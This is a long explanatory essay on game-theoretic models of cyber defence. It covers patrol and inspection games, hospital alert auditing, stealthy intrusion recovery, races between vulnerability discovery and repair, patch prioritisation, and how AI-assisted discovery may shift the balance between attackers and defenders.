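Researchers call models of this kind security games, and security agencies have used them to plan patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues describe two programs, ARMOR for the police at Los Angeles International Airport and IRIS for the US Federal Air Marshals Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights. Both programs calculate a mixed strategy for the defender to commit to.

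Like the guard who tosses a coin, the defender has to hide where its watchers are on the day. If there are more equal vulnerabilities than watchers, an attacker that can see the watchers will choose an unwatched vulnerability and always succeed. The best the defender can hope for in that game is therefore 1 − k/N.

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, study a defender who places a limited number of detectors on a network that an intruder has already entered. They deliberately use fixed rather than random placements, because they think security teams need clear decisions and often find random ones hard to carry out. The defender fares worst if the intruder knows where the detectors are, and they treat an intruder who knows nothing as the defender's best case.

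Optimised detector placements were tested on maps of the possible steps in attacks on one computer network and two robotic systems, and they did significantly better than simple rules of thumb. A fixed placement is most promising when many routes pass through the same point, because one detector there can cover all of them. The game with N equal vulnerabilities has no such points.

Letting the attacker see the patrol plan can help the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, one patrol and an attacker that hits two targets at once. If the most sensitive target is attacked, the defender loses 11 without a patrol there and 10 with one. For each of the other two targets, the losses are 3 and 0.

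If the attacker can see the plan, the defender guards the sensitive target two thirds of the time, just often enough to deter an attack on it. The attacker hits the other two, and the defender loses 5 on average. If the attacker can't see the plan, guarding the sensitive target doesn't deter an attack and reduces the loss by only 1. The defender therefore guards the other two, the attacker always hits the sensitive one, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

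This conflict is much rarer when the attacker hits only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in this case the best plan to announce is also an equilibrium plan against an attacker who can't see it, as long as each patrol can cover fewer targets than its maximum. Air marshals don't meet this condition because they must fly complete tours. But experiments with games that break the condition still almost always produced a plan that worked in both situations.

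### Inspections spread over time

A defender's monitoring can also be limited over time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises Melvin Dresher's classic game, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods. The other player can break the rules in at most one period and can count the inspections. While the inspector has some inspections left, but fewer than the remaining periods, both players choose at random in each period.

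Suppose a guard has one inspection to use over two nights. A thief gains 1 by breaking in on a night without an inspection, loses 1 if the guard catches him, and gets nothing if he never tries. If he waits through the first night, he can safely break in on the second if the guard has used the inspection, but has to give up if the guard has saved it.

Let p be the chance that the guard inspects on the first night. The thief gains (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average if he breaks in that night, and p if he waits. The guard does best by making these equal, which gives p = 1/3 and an expected gain of 1/3 for the thief.

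Longer games can be solved by working backwards from the last night. With one inspection over n nights, the thief's expected gain is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for three nights and about 0.82 for ten.

Better discovery can leave fewer inspections for each vulnerability, because it doesn't add any nights. Suppose a company can carry out ten inspections in ten nights. If it has only one vulnerability to watch, it can inspect that one every night, and a thief gains nothing. If it has ten and inspects each once, a thief who has picked one can expect to gain 0.82.

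### Too many alerts to investigate

Many organisations monitor their systems by investigating alerts, which are automatic warnings of suspicious activity. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of monitoring at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Hospitals often give staff broad access to patients' electronic records because it is hard to predict who will need which record. Employees can misuse that access, so the hospital uses alerts to flag possible misuse, such as an employee opening the record of someone with the same surname. On a typical workday, staff accessed records about 1.8 million times and set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the hospital's privacy officers could investigate.

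In the study's game, an auditor chooses a random order for investigating the types of alert and a limit on the effort for each type. Each potential wrongdoer knows this policy and either picks a record to open or stays honest. The probability that the auditor catches a violation is again roughly k/N, where k is the number of alerts of that type it investigates and N is the total number of alerts of that type, which all look alike.

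Yan and colleagues tested their method on logs of 48.6 million accesses from 28 consecutive workdays in 2017. They removed repeat visits by the same employee to the same record on the same day. They then defined seven types of alert, based on whether the employee and the patient shared a surname, a department or an address, or lived near each other. These types produced about 420 alerts a day on average.

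For the game, they randomly sampled 50 employees and 50 patients, which gave 2,500 possible violations, and assumed that every employee was willing to commit one. An employee gained between 10 and 27 points from a violation the auditor missed and lost 15 for one the auditor caught. The employee also lost one point for each attempt, whether or not the auditor caught it.

They varied the budget from 10 to 100 investigations a day and compared their policy with three simpler ones. One put the types of alert in a random order, another set random limits for each type, and the third always began with the types where a violation would do the most harm. Their policy led to smaller losses than all three. Beginning with the most harmful types did especially badly, because wrongdoers could predict what the auditor would investigate and choose something else.

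With 90 or more investigations a day, the auditor's loss fell to zero because every employee did better by staying honest, even though 90 investigations cover only about a fifth of an average day's alerts. This result may not hold more widely. On the study's payoffs, the chance of getting caught must be at least 36% to keep an employee who could gain 10 honest, and at least 62% for one who could gain 27. Reaching these levels for all seven types would take roughly 180 investigations on an average day, so the result probably depends on which alerts the sampled employees could set off.

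Yan and colleagues call their payoffs ad hoc and say it is unclear how sensitive the results are to them. They also assume that the auditor knows who the potential wrongdoers are and that each violation happens in an instant. The study didn't vary either side's ability to discover vulnerabilities. But in its model, if a new detection rule doubled the harmless alerts of one type, the same number of investigations would be half as likely to catch a violation of that type.

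### Intruders the defender can't see

A defender may not know whether an attack has succeeded. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) models this situation by extending FlipIt, a game that researchers proposed after an attack on the security company RSA. An attacker secretly takes over some of a system's N nodes. The defender can recover a node at any time, for example by replacing a secret key that the attacker may have stolen, but there is a cap on how often the defender can do this across all the nodes.

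Recovery takes effect immediately but doesn't stop the attacker from returning, so the defender has to keep doing it, just as it has to keep monitoring. The attacker sees every recovery, but each new attack takes time to succeed. The attacker can also target only a limited number of nodes at once, on average.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the attacker's waiting times before each attack on a node are independent and follow the same distribution, the defender's best response is to recover that node at regular intervals. Suppose every attack starts immediately after a recovery and takes two days to succeed. Over ten days, two five-day intervals give the defender four safe days, two in each interval. A one-day interval followed by a nine-day interval gives only three, because the first adds one safe day and the second adds two.

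In the same example, the attacker controls each node for more of the time when the defender has more nodes to protect. Suppose the defender recovers one node a day in rotation. With five nodes, the defender recovers each one every five days, so the attacker controls it for three days out of five, or 60% of the time. With ten nodes, the attacker controls each one 80% of the time, and with 20 nodes, 90%. For N nodes, the fraction is 1 − 2/N, the same as for two watchers and N equal vulnerabilities.

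The attacker doesn't need more resources as the number of nodes, N, grows. It starts one attack after each daily recovery, and each attack lasts two days, so it always has two under way, whether there are five nodes or 500. Better discovery could increase N by giving the attacker a way into nodes it couldn't attack before.

Zhang and colleagues also question a standard assumption of security games, that attackers know the probabilities behind a patrol plan but can't see the patrols themselves. A highly adaptive attacker might watch the patrols and strike before the defender changes its plan. In that case, randomness would protect the defender less than the earlier calculations suggest.

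### Can the defender ignore its own discoveries?

In a zero-sum game, a defender can ignore any extra vulnerabilities it discovers. If it plays well, better discovery can therefore hurt it only through what the attacker finds.

The example with five vulnerabilities shows this. If only the defender finds the two new ones worth 8 and 6, and it knows that the attacker hasn't, w stays at 5.11. If only the attacker finds them, it can attack the one worth 8, which nobody is watching, and gain 8 every time. If both sides find them, w is 5.85. When the attacker has found them, the defender's own discovery therefore reduces the attacker's expected gain from 8 to 5.85, so limited attention alone is not a reason for a defender to stop searching.

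Defenders can still use their discoveries badly, especially if they don't know what the attacker has found. Suppose a defender with one watcher knows about the same three equal vulnerabilities as the attacker, and then finds seven that the attacker has missed. If the defender spreads its watcher evenly over all ten, its chance of stopping an attack falls from 33% to 10%.

### Can the threat of capture deter attackers?

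Watching may do more than stop individual attacks. Suppose an attacker that the defender catches pays a penalty F. With N equal vulnerabilities worth v each, the expected gain from an attack becomes

(1 − k/N)v − (k/N)F

The attack is worth making only if k/N is less than v/(v + F). If a success is worth v = 10 and the penalty is F = 40, one watcher is enough to deter an attack when there are five or fewer vulnerabilities. With ten, the attacker can expect to gain 5 from an attack.

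Deterrence lets a fixed number of watchers protect more vulnerabilities, but there is still a limit. Deterrence can fail abruptly at that limit, because one extra vulnerability may be enough to make attacking worthwhile. The defender must also be able to impose the penalty. A hospital can dismiss an employee who snoops on patients, but a company that detects a hacker in another country may be able to do little more than block the attempt.

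### What if monitoring capacity grows too?

If better technology also lets the defender monitor more vulnerabilities with the same resources, the defender may be able to keep up. With 30 equal vulnerabilities and ten perfect watchers, the attacker has the same 67% chance of success as with three vulnerabilities and one watcher.

Adding investigations can help the defender most when capacity is small. Yan and colleagues also ran a test on synthetic data, with five attackers and an average of about 19 alerts per round. Raising the number of investigations from two to four reduced the attackers' combined gain by about 4.6 points, while raising it from 18 to 20 reduced it by only 0.7.

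In the example with unequal values, a second watcher cuts w from 5.11 to 3.12. If both sides then discover the two vulnerabilities worth 8 and 6, w rises to 4.39, still below the 5.11 with one watcher and no new discoveries. To keep w at 5.11 after those two discoveries, the defender would need the equivalent of about 1.5 watchers.

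## The case that repair capacity decides the outcome

A defender that can patch doesn't have to watch each vulnerability forever, but it still needs time to repair what it finds. If repairs are slow, better discovery may do little to stop attackers.

### The race to find a vulnerability

Suppose an attacker and a defender are looking for the same vulnerability, and each finds it at a random moment. The defender's discovery rate is δd and the attacker's is δa. A rate of 0.25 per month means that the defender takes four months on average, and that its chance of success in the coming month doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. The chance that the defender finds the vulnerability first is

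δd / (δd + δa)

because at any moment the odds that the next find is the defender's are δd to δa. With rates of 0.25 and 0.4, the defender wins 38% of the time. If both sides search twice as fast, the rates become 0.5 and 0.8, and the defender still wins 38% of the time. The race just ends sooner.

But the defender also has to finish its repair before the attacker finds the vulnerability. If repairs finish at random moments too, at rate r, the chance of this is

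δd / (δd + δa) × r / (r + δa)

When r is 0.2, repairs take five months on average and the defender succeeds only 13% of the time. Doubling both discovery rates without speeding up repairs lowers its success rate to 8%, because the attacker needs less time while repairs take just as long. Doubling the repair rate as well brings the success rate back to 13%.

### A game in which delay is costly

A vulnerability that attackers can use for a day usually does less harm than one they can use for a year. Baiardi's *Allocating Resources to the Search for Vulnerabilities In Information Infrastructures* builds this into a zero-sum game. The defender runs several types of component, each with one vulnerability, and both players divide a fixed number of searchers among the types. If each of the defender's Nd searchers has a small chance pd of finding a vulnerability in a given week, the defender finds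 it after about 1/(pd × Nd) weeks. The same formula applies to the attacker, with pa and Na.

The defender's loss is proportional to the time for which an attack is ready and the patch is not:

exposure = (1/(pd × Nd) + patch time) − (1/(pa × Na) + attack time)

If the result is negative, the patch comes first and the defender loses nothing. The table uses invented numbers for a defender that finds vulnerabilities twice as fast as the attacker but needs eight weeks to prepare a patch, while the attacker needs two weeks to prepare an attack.

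| Search speed on both sides | Defender finds it | Patch ready | Attacker finds it | Attack ready | Weeks of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Week 10 | Week 18 | Week 20 | Week 22 | 0 |
| Twice as fast | Week 5 | Week 13 | Week 10 | Week 12 | 1 |
| Ten times as fast | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 2 | Week 4 | 5 |

By finding the vulnerability first, the defender gains a ten-week head start, but this falls to one week when both sides search ten times as fast. As search times shrink towards zero, the exposure approaches six weeks, the difference between the patch time and the attack time. If the defender could prepare a patch faster than the attacker could prepare an attack, faster searching by both sides would leave no exposure.

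The defender also has to decide where to search. Suppose that, in the version without delays, there are two types of component and each side has ten equally good searchers. If both sides put five on each type, they find the vulnerabilities at the same time on average, and the defender loses nothing. But if the attacker moves all ten to one type, it finds the vulnerability there in half the time. To be safe wherever the attacker looks, the defender needs ten searchers on each type, which would mean 500 searchers for 50 types.

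Baiardi calls this an overflow allocation and considers it inefficient, because most of the defender's searchers achieve nothing when the attacker can concentrate on only one type at a time. A defender with too few searchers for this allocation has to guess where the attacker will search.

These calculations use average times, which makes the defender look safer than it is. If both sides take 20 weeks on average, Baiardi's formula without delays gives no exposure. In a race between two random clocks, the attacker would finish first half the time, and the defender would then need another 20 weeks on average. The average exposure would therefore be ten weeks.

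### Waiting for repair

Baiardi's patch time is fixed, but a busy repair team takes longer to patch a new vulnerability because it has to repair earlier ones first. In the model by Cosandal and colleagues, developers create vulnerabilities at rate γ. The defender discovers each one after a random delay and adds it to a queue, then repairs them one at a time, in order of discovery, at rate μ.

In their main example, γ is 0.8 and μ is 1. If the unit of time is a month, a repair takes a month on average, but a vulnerability spends five months in the queue. The average time from discovery to patch is

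1 / (μ − γ)

and the net repair rate, μ − γ, is only 0.2. Doubling μ to 2 raises the net rate to 1.2 and cuts the average time to 25 days or so. A team that is barely keeping up therefore gains far more than a factor of two from doubling its capacity. If γ is as high as μ or higher, the queue grows without limit, however well the defender searches.

A new discovery tool may lengthen this queue by uncovering years of old vulnerabilities at once. The increase is temporary, because the defender can't keep finding vulnerabilities faster than developers create them, but it can last years. A company that repairs 100 vulnerabilities a month and receives 80 new ones would need 50 months to clear an extra 1,000. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) simulates this kind of overload and finds that backlogs grow rapidly once useful discoveries arrive faster than the defender can make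 repairs.

Better discovery doesn't always slow repairs, though. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that vendors with access to Claude Mythos Preview did not slow down relative to other vendors in fixing reported flaws, at least for flaws they had fixed and disclosed.

### When attackers attract more attackers

Cosandal and colleagues also let the number of attackers grow while a vulnerability stays open. New attackers arrive independently at rate λ₀, and each active attacker attracts others at rate λ, as might happen if attackers share their methods. Each attacker exploits the vulnerability at rate θ and then leaves. The attackers' net growth rate is therefore κ = λ − θ.

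The number of exploits to expect before the patch is finite only if κ is below both the discovery rate and the net repair rate:

κ < δd and κ < μ − γ

When both conditions hold, the expected number per vulnerability is

(θλ₀/κ) × [(g − 1)/κ − 1/(μ − γ) − 1/δd]

where g = δd(μ − γ) / [(μ − γ − κ)(δd − κ)].

In the example, λ and λ₀ are both 0.4 and θ is 0.25, so the attackers' growth rate is 0.15. The discovery rate is 0.25 and the net repair rate is 0.20, so both conditions hold. With these values, g = 10 and the formula gives about 0.67 × (60 − 5 − 4), or 34 exploits.

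Cosandal and colleagues then double the attackers' two arrival rates and the defender's discovery and repair rates. The expected number of exploits becomes unbounded, because the attackers now grow at a rate of 0.55 and the defender discovers vulnerabilities at a rate of only 0.50. Repair is no longer the bottleneck, since its net rate has risen to 1.20.

Doubling has unequal effects here because some rates stay fixed. Attackers leave no faster than before, so doubling λ multiplies their net growth by almost four. Developers create no more vulnerabilities, so the net repair rate rises sixfold. The discovery rate has nothing subtracted from it, so it only doubles. The table shows what the same formula gives if the fixed rates double too.

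| Rates that double | Attacker growth | Discovery | Net repair | Expected exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attacker arrivals, discovery, repair | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |
| The same, plus the exploit rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| The same, plus the creation of vulnerabilities | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

In the third row, faster exploitation saves the defender, which looks odd. It happens because an attacker in this model leaves after one exploit, so quicker attackers spend less time attracting others. That assumption may poorly describe attackers who reuse a method against many victims.

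In the last row, everything happens twice as fast. Each vulnerability is exploited as many times as before, but twice as many vulnerabilities appear each month, so exploits per month double. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) speed up arrivals, exploits and patching together in an earlier queue model and find that the rate of successful exploits can rise by a larger factor than the speedup.

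### Why the average can be infinite

The average number of exploits per vulnerability can be unbounded even when most vulnerabilities suffer only a few. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 open vulnerabilities and one attacker on each. Every month it repairs half of those still open, and the number of attackers on each of the others triples. There are 1,000 attackers in the first month, 1,500 in the second and 2,250 in the third. Few vulnerabilities stay open for long, but those that do attract so many attackers that the total keeps growing. If the attackers on each open vulnerability grew by only 50% a month, the total would shrink from 1,000 to 750 and then to about 560.

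For a typical vulnerability, the doubling by Cosandal and colleagues helps the defender. The average time from creation to patch falls from nine months to less than three. A vulnerability that stays open for exactly the average time would be exploited an expected 6.7 times before the doubling and 1.4 times after it. The chance that the defender closes a vulnerability before any attacker finds it rises from 13% to 23%. The average outcome gets worse only because the defender takes unusually long to discover a few vulnerabilities.

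Real attackers can't multiply forever because they would run out of victims, but the average can still get worse when their growth has a limit. If users replaced the software after 20 months, ending all attacks on it, the doubling would raise the expected number of exploits per vulnerability from about 13 to 20.

Long patching delays may be more common than the model assumes. Yun and colleagues found heavy-tailed patching times in a dataset of more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software, so very long waits are much more common there than with the random clocks used here. If the tail is heavy enough, any steady exponential growth in the number of attackers makes the expected number of exploits infinite.

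### Dividing a budget between finding and fixing

In the original example, the defender gains more from extra repair than from extra discovery. Adding 0.25 to the discovery rate cuts the expected number of exploits from 34 to 16, while adding 0.25 to the repair rate cuts it to 8. Even if the defender discovered every vulnerability instantly, the expected number would still be 10. If the attackers' growth rate reached 0.20, the expected number would be unbounded no matter how fast the defender discovered vulnerabilities.

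Cosandal and colleagues work out the best way to divide a fixed budget b, assuming that a unit of discovery costs as much as a unit of repair:

δd = (b − γ)/2 and μ = (b + γ)/2

The defender first spends γ on repair to keep pace with new vulnerabilities, then divides the rest equally between discovery and further repair. This makes the discovery rate equal to the net repair rate. With the example's budget of 1.25, the best choice is 0.225 for discovery and 1.025 for repair. More than four fifths of the budget goes to repair, and the expected number of exploits falls from 34 to about 30.

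An equal division works best because each vulnerability has to go through both discovery and repair. If one stage is much slower, vulnerabilities wait there, and speeding up the other does little to help. The proof covers any pattern of attacker growth that doesn't depend on how long the vulnerability will stay open. But equal costs are a strong assumption. AI might make discovery much cheaper than repair, which would change the best division.

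### What if attackers lose interest?

Attackers may lose interest in a vulnerability as it ages. In a second version of the model, an attacker's ability to attract others fades exponentially after the first attacker finds the vulnerability. The number of attackers can rise at first but eventually falls, so the expected number of exploits is always finite, even if the defender never patches.

Fading interest can reverse the effect of doubling both sides' capabilities. If the rates match the main example and an attacker's power to attract others halves about every seven months, the formula gives 1.9 expected exploits before the doubling and 1.4 after it. These numbers are much lower than 34, partly because this version has no independent arrivals after the first attacker. If interest fades slowly enough, the doubling hurts the defender again, so the harm in the main example depends on attackers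 continuing to attract others for a long time.

### Choosing which vulnerabilities to patch

A defender with a long queue can choose which vulnerabilities to repair first. *Reducing Attack Surface by Learning Adversarial Bag of Tricks* (Goohs, Mier and colleagues, 2022) treats this choice as a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. Each vulnerability i has a hazard score hᵢ, and the defender chooses how many copies xᵢ to patch across its machines to maximize the total of hᵢxᵢ within its budget. Patching a vulnerability has a set-up cost, plus a cost for each machine patched.

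Suppose a team has ten hours and faces three vulnerabilities. Each patch takes one hour per machine after set-up.

| Vulnerability | Hazard score | Machines affected | Set-up hours | Total hours | Hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 15 |

If the team starts with A, the most severe, it removes 18 points of hazard and has too little time left to patch even one copy of B or C. If it patches B and C instead, it removes 33 points.

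How well this plan works depends on the scores. The widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity on a scale up to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability soon. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared the two on records of real exploitation, with the same amount of patching in each case. Patching by CVSS would have covered 33.5% of the exploited vulnerabilities, while patching by the third version of EPSS would have covered 90.4%.

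The defender can also wait for evidence of attacks before fixing a vulnerability. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. *KEVGraph* (2026) notes that a directive requires federal civilian agencies to fix these by set deadlines. It also reports that in one collection of JavaScript packages, a team working in order of CVSS severity would not have reached a vulnerability from the catalogue until the 18th step. But a defender that waits for a vulnerability to appear in the catalogue acts only after attackers have exploited it.

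### When attackers respond to the patches

Recorded attacks show what attackers did against the defences of the time. A patching rule that would have stopped most of those attacks may do badly once attackers respond to it. Suppose a company can patch two of these four equally harmful vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Program | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Web server | 60 |
| B | Web server | 10 |
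| C | Email server | 25 |
| D | Email server | 5 |

Patching the two most attacked vulnerabilities, A and C, would have blocked 85 of the 100 recorded attacks. Patching both vulnerabilities in the web server, A and B, would have blocked only 70. But suppose attackers who find one vulnerability closed try the other one in the same program. Then patching A and C blocks nothing, while patching A and B still blocks all 70 attacks on the web server, so the test on recorded attacks ranks the two rules in the wrong order.

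The knapsack plan has the same weakness, because Goohs, Mier and colleagues assume that attackers choose vulnerabilities in proportion to their public hazard scores, whether or not the defender has patched them. They call this assumption overly simplistic and suggest that defenders should learn attackers' preferences from experience.

Goohs, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations*, give the attacker a budget and a knapsack problem of its own. If the attacker can predict the defender's best plan, it prepares attacks on whatever that plan leaves open. The defender then does better to change its plan, which gives the attacker reason to change too. Because there are finitely many plans, these changes eventually repeat in a cycle. As with the guard and the two doors, the solution is to randomise. The paper predicts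 that public severity scores will intensify this second-guessing, because they help each side predict the other's plan.

*CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates an attacker and a defender that both revise their beliefs as the conflict unfolds. The defender considers how important each machine is as well as how dangerous each vulnerability is, and it protects the network better than one that relies on CVSS alone. This tests the rule against an attacker that can respond, but the result still depends on how realistic that attacker is.

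### How a patch can help attackers

Publishing a patch can increase the danger to customers who haven't installed it, because attackers can find the vulnerability by comparing the old and new versions of the program. The company's public description of the vulnerability may also help attackers.

Suppose 1,000 customers use a program with a vulnerability that only the company knows about, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding it independently this year. If the company keeps quiet, the attacker has a 5% chance of being able to attack all 1,000 customers, or 50 on average. If the company publishes a patch and the attacker works out the vulnerability while 10% of customers have yet to install the patch, the attacker can attack 100. Publishing reduces the number only if fewer than 5% of customers are still unpatched at that point. Publishing compares better over a longer period, because customers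 eventually install the patch, while the chance of an independent discovery keeps growing if the company does nothing.

AI can reduce the time customers have to install a patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a security researcher who asked GPT-4 to analyse the patches for a flaw in Erlang's software for secure remote connections, and used the result to build a working attack. One of the paper's two authors also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exploit several serious vulnerabilities within hours, working from their published descriptions and the code's change history.

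A patch may also point attackers towards similar vulnerabilities that remain open. In the paper's example, Microsoft announced a patch for a vulnerability in SharePoint, its file-sharing program, and days later Chinese state attackers began exploiting a similar, unpatched one.

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects AI discovery to favour defenders in the long run but predicts a difficult period in 2026 and 2027 because users are slow to install patches. Some users can't patch promptly, because many internet-connected devices rarely receive updates and some older ones can't receive them at all. A patch can also break a working system, so a cautious organisation may have good reasons to test it first.

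### Organisations that patch slowly

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI will be especially dangerous for what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. In a UK government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

According to the paper, many of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce. A criminal won't spend $5,000 of labour attacking a firm if he expects to gain only $2,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same firm becomes worth attacking, even though its security hasn't changed. AI may also let less skilled people carry out attacks and make it harder for the police to identify them.

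Faster attacks make slow patching more dangerous as well. If attackers need 30 days to turn a new patch into an attack, a firm that installs patches after 14 days is safe, and one that takes 60 days is exposed for 30. If attackers need only one day, the first firm is exposed for 13 days and the second for 59. The paper therefore warns that slow organisations will need to become faster than today's best defenders.

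Two attacks from 2017 show how repair can fail even when a patch exists. The WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers about two months after Microsoft released a patch that would have protected them. At the credit-reporting company Equifax, staff began patching a serious vulnerability as soon as they learned of it, but the company had no reliable list of the software it was running, and they missed one old web application. Attackers used that application to steal records on about 148 million Americans.

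AI could help by keeping an inventory of an organisation's software, identifying the machines that need a patch and looking for suspicious activity on the network. The paper predicts that defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders. But every organisation has a different mix of systems, so these tools take time and money to set up, and the organisations that need them most are the least able to spare either. AI that writes patches faster would help these organisations less, because they are already slow to install the patches they have.

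A company that puts off better security because an occasional attack seems cheaper may stay exposed for a long time after it is attacked. According to the paper, a sudden wave of attacks could cause a shortage of security experts, and modernising old systems can take years. Much of the harm also falls on other people, such as customers whose personal details the attackers steal.

Faster patching would not stop every attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that attackers exploited vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and abused login credentials in 22%. It also notes that much of the exploitation in companies involves known vulnerabilities and late patches, and suggests that AI may help defenders most by shortening repair time.

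An organisation that can't patch quickly can still limit how far an intruder gets. In Faghani's simulations of networks where many machines depend on a few central ones, dividing the network into separate parts could reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repair alone. The best results came from doing both.

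## Where the games differ, shown in one example

The models behind the patching and monitoring results differ in other ways, such as how often the attacker strikes and whether new vulnerabilities appear. A single numerical example lets us change one assumption at a time.

A system has N = 10 vulnerabilities. The attacker and the defender each find any given vulnerability with probability p, and their finds are independent. The patching defender immediately patches every vulnerability it finds. The monitoring defender watches up to k = 3 of its finds, which it picks at random because it doesn't know what the attacker has found. Better discovery means a higher p for both sides. All the figures are calculated from the formulas and rules given here and don't come from a published study.

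### Counting usable vulnerabilities

In the patching game, the attacker finds a given vulnerability with probability p and the defender misses it with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of usable ones is

10p(1 − p)

which is Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day formula for equal effort, written in terms of p.

In the monitoring game, let M be the number of vulnerabilities the defender finds. The average number it watches is

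W = P(M = 1) + 2 × P(M = 2) + 3 × P(M ≥ 3)

All ten vulnerabilities have the same chance of being under watch, W/10, so the expected number of usable ones is

p(10 − W)

| Discovery chance p | Average number watched, W | Usable with patching | Usable with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.44 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 7 |

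At p = 0.1, the defender finds one vulnerability on average and has only a 1.3% chance of finding more than the three it can watch. It can almost always watch everything it finds, so the two games give nearly the same result. The results differ more when the defender finds more vulnerabilities than it can watch. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the number of usable vulnerabilities from 2.5 to 0.9 in the patching game but raises it from 3.5 to 6.3 in the monitoring game.

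### Measuring one attack instead

The attacker may get only one attempt. If it picks one of its finds at random, without knowing which are closed or under watch, its chance of success is

- patching: [1 − (1 − p)^10] × (1 − p)
- monitoring: [1 − (1 − p)^10] × (1 − W/10)

The part in square brackets is the chance that the attacker has found anything at all.

| Discovery chance p | Success with patching | Success with monitoring |
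|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

With monitoring, the attacker's chance peaks at about 0.74 when p is about 0.25, then falls to 1 − k/N, or 0.70, as p increases further. By then the attacker nearly always has something to attack, and the defender monitors three in ten vulnerabilities however many the attacker has found. The number of usable vulnerabilities keeps rising with p, but an attacker with one attempt can't benefit from the extra ones.

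In the patching game, the number of usable vulnerabilities peaks at p = 0.5, while the success of a single attack peaks at about p = 0.2. A defender that cares about single attacks therefore starts to benefit from better discovery at a much lower p.

### More than one attack at a time

An attacker that targets several discovered vulnerabilities at once needs only one attempt to succeed. The table shows its chance of at least one success when p = 0.9.

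| Simultaneous attacks | Patching | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 19% | 93% |
| 3 | 27% | 99% |
| 4 | 34% | 100% |

If the attacker tries everything it has found, its chance in the patching game rises to 61%, the same as at p = 0.1.

Korzhyk and colleagues show that when all targets are equal, the defender's best plan is to cover every target equally often, whether it faces one attack or two simultaneous ones. A monitoring defender therefore can't offset the extra attack by moving its watchers around.

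Their result extends to unequal targets as long as the attacker can multiply its attack probabilities by the number of attacks without any exceeding 100%. In the earlier example with five vulnerabilities, the attacker chose the vulnerability worth 6 with probability 42.6%. Two simultaneous attacks would raise this to 85%, so the defender could keep its plan. With three, the defender would have to change its plan, because the probability would need to be 128%, which is impossible.

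### When both sides find the same vulnerabilities

At the opposite extreme from independence, each side still finds a given vulnerability with chance p, but their finds are always identical. A patching defender then leaves nothing usable. A monitoring defender leaves whatever exceeds its capacity:

| Discovery chance p | Usable, independent finds | Usable, identical finds | Success of one attack, independent finds | Success of one attack, identical finds |
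|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Overlap helps the monitoring defender at every level of discovery below 1, because the defender no longer wastes watchers on vulnerabilities the attacker hasn't found. But it also means the attacker gains more from better discovery. When both sides find the same vulnerabilities, the chance that a single attack succeeds rises from almost zero to 0.70 as discovery improves, instead of levelling off early.

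### When monitoring capacity grows as well

A better tool may improve monitoring along with discovery.

Doubling both p and monitoring capacity can help either side. If p rises from 0.5 to 1 and capacity from three to six, the expected number of usable vulnerabilities rises from 3.5 to 4. If capacity instead rises from four to eight, with the same change in p, the number falls from 3.1 to 2. The defender benefits from the doubling only if it already watches a large enough share of the system.

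### What changes after the first round

So far, the patching defender could close any number of vulnerabilities per round. If it can close only three, it does exactly as well in the first round as a defender that monitors three, so the monitoring column in the first table applies to both.

The difference appears in the second round, because the patching defender can leave its first three patches in place and close three more. When p = 1, its opponent's usable vulnerabilities fall from 7 to 4, then 1, then 0. The monitoring defender has to use the same three watchers again, so the number of usable vulnerabilities stays at 7.

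If the attacker tries one of the original ten at random each round, it can expect 0.7 successes in the first round of either game. Over 20 rounds, it can expect 1.2 successes against the patching defender and 14 against the monitoring defender.

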